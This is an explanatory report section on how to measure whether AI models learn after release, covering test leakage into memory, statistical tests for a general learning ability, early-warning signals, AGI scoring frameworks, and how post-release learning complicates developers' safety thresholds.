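If a user deletes a memory in April, the test can no longer use a frozen copy from January that still contains it. The firm can use volunteers or invented accounts instead, though their memories will be less realistic. It can also keep a copy made before any user data arrived, which is enough to measure forgetting but not to compare one user's memory at different dates. Removing a person's data from updated weights is harder than deleting a record, so the frozen copy should also predate any weight updates that used such data.

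### Tests that leak into memory

Testing a disposable copy stops the agent from saving notes about the test, but questions can still reach its memory by other routes. A developer might discuss a failed question with the live assistant, or the vendor might collect the test session and train on it.

If the firm puts a unique phrase in each test task, it can search the stored notes for leaks. It can't search weights this way, so it also needs a second set of questions that the system has never encountered. Suppose the frozen copy scores 60% on both sets, while the current version scores 80% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones. Then only 8 of the 20 points gained on the old questions carry over to new ones, and the other 12 probably come from having encountered the old questions before.

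### Users change too

People learn to phrase their requests to an assistant better, stop asking for things it does badly, and trust it with harder work as it improves. The success rate in live use can therefore hide or exaggerate how much the assistant itself has learned.

In this invented example, the assistant improves on both easy and hard requests, but its overall success rate stays the same:

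| | Easy requests | Success on easy | Success on hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% of all requests | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| June | 40% of all requests | 88% | 58% | 70% |

Repeating fixed tasks removes the effect of the changing mix of tasks, but it also leaves out the user, who in real work might notice and correct a mistake halfway through. To include users, a firm can randomly assign those who agree an assistant with or without memory. It should assign whole teams rather than single requests, because someone whose assistant remembers only half the time would soon start repeating every instruction, which would make the version without memory look better than it is.

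## Which measurements would give early warning of a general learning ability?

A general learning ability would let a system get better at almost any kind of work through experience. It could arrive as one ability that improves retention, updating, transfer and resistance to forgetting together, or these components could improve separately until a system had them all. If the components share a cause, a sharp rise in one is an early sign that the others may improve too. Otherwise, a system with a much better memory may be no closer to learning an unfamiliar job.

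### One ability or several?

The main reason to expect a single ability is that all four components depend partly on understanding what an experience means. A coding assistant that understands why a caching trick worked in billing is more likely to recall it at the right moment, notice when it no longer applies and adapt it for stock control. There is a precedent in human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

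But the components can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a search that misses a note or a training update that overwrites a skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, that a person's ability to learn skills can differ from their ability to learn facts.

*Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) looked for a similar split inside transformers. In one experiment, a model that had memorised some data learned a new procedure, and the researchers measured how well it learned the procedure and what share of the data it retained. In another, the model learned the procedure first and then memorised new data. How well a part of the network learned new material and how well it preserved old material depended on different aspects of that part's role. This result counts against the simplest one-ability view, though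 it may not apply to agents that learn through notes.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A simple model can represent both hypotheses:

$$x_{ic} = a_c\,G_i + b_c\,B_i + u_{ic}$$

Here $x_{ic}$ is system $i$'s score on component $c$, with forgetting reversed so that a higher score means a smaller loss. $G_i$ is the system's general learning ability, $B_i$ is its base ability before any experience, and $u_{ic}$ is everything specific to that component. The weights $a_c$ and $b_c$ set how much the score depends on each ability. If all these quantities are on a standard scale and unrelated to one another, the correlation between components $c$ and $d$ is

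$$r_{cd} = a_c a_d + b_c b_d$$

The $a$ weights are positive if there is one general learning ability and zero if the abilities are separate. But the correlation is 0.64 both when every $a$ is 0.8 and every $b$ is 0, and when every $a$ is 0 and every $b$ is 0.8. Raw correlations therefore can't distinguish a general learning ability from the tendency of strong models to do everything well.

A partial correlation removes the effect of base ability:

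$$r_{cd\cdot B} = \frac{r_{cd}-r_{cB}\,r_{dB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cB}^2)(1-r_{dB}^2)}}$$

In the first case, the scores are unrelated to base ability, so the result stays at 0.64. In the second, each score correlates at 0.8 with base ability, and the result is (0.64 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.

The four components can be split into two pairs in three ways. If a single ability produces all the remaining correlations, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product for each split. Suppose retention and updating correlate at 0.6, transfer and resistance to forgetting also correlate at 0.6, and every other pair correlates at 0.1. The products are 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01, so two abilities would fit better than one. A trade-off between stability and plasticity could also make some correlations negative.

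Correlated scores wouldn't prove that a single general learning ability exists. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical factor, which summarises correlated scores, from a causal one, which produces them. Separate abilities can create a statistical factor if each test draws on a mixture of them. A statistical factor can also appear when a developer improves its memory system, search and training in the same release.

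### Removing base ability

On *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest 12-hour score in all six families of tasks, from software to mathematics, and GPT-5.5 came second in all six. This consistent ranking suggests a general ability, which could be mainly base ability rather than an ability to learn, because most of the differences between models were already present after two hours.

Krakauer measured a similar effect on ordinary benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47–72% of the variation in individual scores, because newer models do better at nearly everything. The first factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks before he removed the time trend, and 77% afterwards.

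To measure learning, testers can start with the gain, which is the stateful score minus the stateless score, using a separate stateless run for each component. If they subtract the same run from two stateful scores, a baseline that is low by chance inflates both gains and produces a spurious correlation between them.

Gains can still depend on base ability, because a stronger model may write better notes and a model near the maximum score has little left to gain. Comparing systems with similar stateless scores helps with both problems. But if whatever makes models more capable also makes them better learners, this comparison hides some of the real differences in learning ability.

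### Why a dozen systems are too few

Suppose two components correlate at 0.5 across 12 systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the data are consistent with either no correlation or a very strong one. With 100 systems, the interval narrows to 0.34 to 0.63.

The 12 systems in *Continual Learning Bench* provide less information than 12 independent ones would, because they use only five different models. The 17 configurations in *Continual Learning Exam* use 11 different models. Noisy scores also weaken the observed correlations. If half the variation in each component's scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.64 will appear as about 0.32.

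Factor analysis looks for a few hidden factors behind many correlated scores, and it needs even more data than a single correlation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) states that the method requires more than 100 systems. It analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests.

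Other results point less clearly to a single factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. That study had only 29 models, and its comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so it may partly reflect size.

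All these studies analysed scores for what models can already do. A strong general factor in those scores doesn't show that the four components of learning also share a general factor.

Small samples also make it easy to read too much into the correlations left after removing a general factor. Krakauer found that seven of these ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and took this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath the general one. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. When five tests count about equally towards a factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, so high scores are offset by low ones. If the remaining scores vary equally on each test, their average correlation must be about −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. Doing the same with four learning components would give an average of about −1/3, whether or not specialised abilities exist.

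An experiment can be more informative when there are few systems to study. Researchers could improve one component and check whether the others change. For example, they could train a model to detect outdated beliefs and then test its skill transfer on unrelated work. If transfer improved too, and training of the same length on something else did not improve it, the two components would share at least part of a cause.

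### How gradual progress can look sudden

Suppose one type of job the coding assistant does needs all four components. If each component works 70% of the time and failures are independent, the assistant completes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of those jobs. If each works 90% of the time, it completes 66%.

| Each component works | Job success, independent failures | Job success, failures always coincide |
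|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 70% | 24% | 70% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% |

Someone who tracked only completed jobs would see success nearly triple, while someone who tracked the components would see each rise by 20 points.

Improving one weak component can produce an even larger jump. If three components work 90% of the time and the fourth only 10%, the assistant completes 7% of jobs. Raising the fourth to 90% lifts success to 66%. An early-warning system should therefore track the weakest component especially closely.

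The middle column depends on the components failing independently, which may not hold. If they all fail on the same difficult jobs, success rises only from 70% to 90%, as in the last column. If their failures overlap as little as possible, success could be as low as 0% when each component works 70% of the time, and 60% when each works 90% of the time.

Researchers can test whether the four components fail independently by scoring each one on every job and comparing the overall success rate with the product of the four components' rates. If each component succeeds on 70% of 200 jobs and failures are independent, the assistant should complete about 48 jobs. If it completes 90, the component failures tend to fall on the same jobs.

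Clustering can come from mixing easy and hard jobs. Suppose each component works 95% of the time on easy jobs and 45% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each component still averages 70%, but the assistant completes 43% of jobs instead of 24%, even though failures are independent within each group. Researchers should therefore make the comparison among jobs of similar difficulty. The result covers only one system's jobs, so it doesn't show whether the components correlate across systems.

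#### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already debated sudden jumps in language models' abilities. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models performed at chance until they reached a certain scale and then did much better.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that exact-match scoring gives no credit until the whole answer is right, while smoother measures, such as the probability of each correct token, improve predictably with scale. If all four tokens of an answer have to be right, the calculation is the same as for the four-component job.

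Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), say the choice of metric doesn't explain every case of emergence. They tied emergence to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous metrics.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models become predictably better at using examples in a prompt and that later training makes them better at following instructions. If this is right, steady growth in a few broad skills made many separate abilities seem to appear suddenly. Something similar could happen with learning after release, and measuring the broad skill directly would then give more warning than tracking performance on individual jobs.

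Whether a jump is "real" matters less for early warning. A firm that needs the whole job done correctly cares about the rise from 24% to 66%, even if a smoother metric shows gradual progress. The smoother metric is still more useful for predicting that rise. Du and colleagues' result is more worrying for forecasters, because a component with its own threshold might show almost no progress until shortly before it improves sharply.

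*Continual Learning Exam* could supply both kinds of measurement, because a system must meet all of about 27 checklist items to pass a level. If items were independent, a system that met 95% of them on average would pass 25% of levels, and one that met 99% would pass 76%. Publishing the share of items met alongside the pass rate would help show when a large rise in the pass rate was near.

Averaging scores over many tasks hides jumps on individual tasks. *EdgeBench*'s smooth curve over 134 tasks can help forecast the average, but it gives little warning of a breakthrough on any one of them.

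### Six candidate signals

#### Gains in unrelated domains

A general learner should benefit from experience in domains as different as law, databases and card games. Testers can measure the gain in each domain and report the smallest as well as the average. Gains of 30, 2, 1 and 0 points across four domains average about 8, and so do gains of 9, 8, 8 and 7, but only the second set suggests a general learning ability.

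A false alarm would likely come from an agent that has only learned the grader's preferred answer format, which could raise its scores on every task at once. The evidence for a general learning ability is mixed so far. Keeping experience helped in most of ContinualSkillBench's comparisons, but *Agent Plasticity* (2026) found that how efficiently agents turn experience into lasting gains on held-out tasks varied substantially between models and between tasks.

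#### Far transfer

Testers can check, for example, whether practice in law helps an agent with finance. A positive result would be more convincing if it held across many pairs of domains.

The main risk is that tasks that seem different rely on the same skill. Legal and financial tasks might both require reading long tables, in which case the agent may have learned only to read tables. Few tests of far transfer exist. Even for closer transfer, *Agent Plasticity* found that gains on the kind of task an agent practised did not always carry over fully to harder settings.

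#### Stability and plasticity rising together

Improving plasticity (the ability to learn new tasks) often reduces stability (the retention of earlier ones), and vice versa, so a rise in both is more informative than a rise in only one. Researchers can plot the two for successive systems to see whether newer ones have more plasticity at the same level of stability. *Physical AI* recommends giving the systems the same task sequences and storage limits, since a system with twice the storage may retain more of what it learned without learning any better.

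Clever engineering, such as freezing a separate set of weights for each skill, can also raise both in a system that may have no general ability to learn.

Trade-offs between learning new things and retaining old ones remain common. In LIBERO, a robotics benchmark that *Physical AI* describes, simply training on one task after another gave better forward transfer than methods designed for lifelong learning, but weaker retention. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the most stable system adapted less well to new information.

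#### Self-written notes that match an expert's

Testers can run the same agent with no notes, with its own notes and with an expert's notes, and calculate how much of the expert's benefit it achieves by itself:

$$\frac{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{expert}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

If an agent scores 8 without notes, 9 with its own notes and 12 with an expert's notes, its notes provide 25% of the benefit of the expert's. A result near 100% could mean that the agent has become good at drawing lessons, or that the expert wrote a poor guide. The ratio also becomes unreliable if the model already knows the task and the expert's notes barely help.

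On EBR-bench, an expert's guide helped agents more than their own notes did. Epoch AI suggested that agents might for a time be able to use good notes but not write them. That would be an early warning, because better note-writing alone would then raise performance across many tasks.

#### Learning that continues with more experience

The best measurement is how much better a system performs with continuous experience than when restarted fresh, measured after, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. Most learning curves flatten, and a system that still benefited from its thousandth task would be quite different from one that stopped improving after its tenth.

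A best-so-far score is a poor substitute because luck alone can raise it. A slow learner can also seem better able to sustain improvement than a fast one that has already reached its ceiling.

*EdgeBench* extended some runs from 12 hours to 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models, and to 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models. The same S-shaped curve explained at least 99.3% of the variation in the averages for the longer runs. The comparison with restarts covered only 12 hours, so the longer runs don't show whether any later improvement came from experience or from extra attempts. It would be a clearer warning if the advantage over restarts kept widening for days.

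#### New domains from fewer examples

A system that learns how to learn should need less experience in each new domain. If an agent needs 40 examples to reach a set standard in its first domain, then 30, 20 and 12 in the next three, while a fresh copy needs about 40 in each, the agent has become a faster learner. Testers would have to vary the order of the domains, because the last one might be easier or more like the earlier ones. They would also need domains that are unlikely to appear in the training data.

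The available evidence, such as the rise in two-hour gains on *EdgeBench*, mostly compares generations of models. It doesn't show that any one agent became a faster learner after release.

This signal is the closest to a direct test of a general learning ability, especially if the new domains have little in common. But it probably appears late, because an agent has to learn several domains before the trend is visible. The agent's notes could improve sooner, but that improvement is easier to explain without a general learning ability.

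Watching all six signals also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round of tests, and the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 26%. Researchers could set the alarm levels in advance and check whether any positive result repeats on new tasks.

### What a profile of abilities can add

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides AGI into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both models scored 0 on long-term memory storage, which includes applying a user's correction later without a reminder, and 4 on long-term memory retrieval, which covers fluency and avoiding invented facts.

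The total therefore more than doubled without any measured progress in storing new experience. A system could reach 90 points this way and still have what Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also warn that a long context window can hide the gap in memory.

Two replies object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system would earn nine points for scoring 90% on processing speed even if it could store nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that penalise weak abilities, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. Three components at 90% and one at zero have an ordinary average of 67.5% but a geometric mean of zero.

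A geometric mean is very sensitive to the weakest component. If that component rises from 1% to 10%, the geometric mean can rise from 29% to 52%. This sensitivity is useful if the rise is real, but near zero a few lucky answers could have almost the same effect. Reporting the full profile of component scores avoids this problem.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten faculties, but they separate learning from memory. They count failing to update knowledge as a failure of learning and losing something already learned as a failure of memory. Learning includes forming concepts, learning from rewards or by watching others, and acquiring skills through practice. Memory includes discarding outdated information and remembering to do something when the occasion arises, as when the coding assistant applies its changelog rule.

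Burnell and colleagues identify learning as one of the areas where existing tests leave large gaps. They propose giving people and systems the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and a system's score would be the percentage of them it outperforms. The example profiles in their framework are hypothetical.

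The two frameworks may also lead to different judgments of an agent with a good notes file. Burnell and colleagues score the whole system, including its built-in tools, and don't require any particular kind of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues see retrieval from a database as a workaround that can hide the lack of an integrated memory. A better harness could therefore raise a system's learning and memory scores under the first framework without convincing Hendrycks and colleagues that its memory had improved.

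*Continual Learning Exam*'s five tiers instead describe how much of the learning process a system can manage without people. They compare with the two profiles as follows:

| | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's framework | *Continual Learning Exam* tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of learning after release | Mainly storage, 10 of 100 points | Learning and memory, two of ten faculties | The whole scale |
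| Standard | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults | Independence from human direction |
| Published result | Storage at 0 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | No scores for real systems | Current agents at the first tier, with signs of the second |
| Possible warning | Storage rises above 0 | A higher percentile for learning | An agent adapts how it learns to unfamiliar fields |

The third tier comes closest to a general learning ability. To reach it, an agent has to handle unfamiliar domains without people supplying a new procedure for each one, while keeping and transferring what it already knows. The exam's completion rate can't show whether an agent has done this, because it doesn't separate learning from existing ability.

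The tiers are also cumulative, but abilities may not develop in that order. An agent might design good experiments, a fourth-tier skill, while still forgetting lessons between projects. A single tier number would not show this unevenness, just as a total AGI score does not show a zero for memory.

### Turning a signal into a safety threshold

AI developers use safety frameworks to tie stronger safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Learning after release makes those thresholds harder to apply because, as Epoch AI points out, a system could acquire a dangerous capability after passing its tests.

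A threshold for a learning system has to specify how much experience the system gets before the test. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards at 50% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the system scores 35% at release, 44% after 100 practice tasks and 53% after 300. A test at release would not show that the system can cross the threshold with practice, but the developer could detect this by testing a copy that has practiced on 300 tasks.

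Such practice may be slow or expensive. Giving the system an expert's notes is a quicker check on what it could do if it learned the right lessons. If it scores 60% with those notes, it is below the threshold only because it can't yet work out the lessons itself or get them from a user. But a low score with the notes doesn't prove the system is safe, because it might discover a method the expert missed.

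Developers could also set a threshold for learning itself, such as a minimum gain in several unfamiliar and harmless domains. Crossing it would show that the release test had become a less reliable guide to what the system could later do, not that the system was dangerous. Developers could then test more often, limit what the system may store, or pause updates until they have tested the current version.
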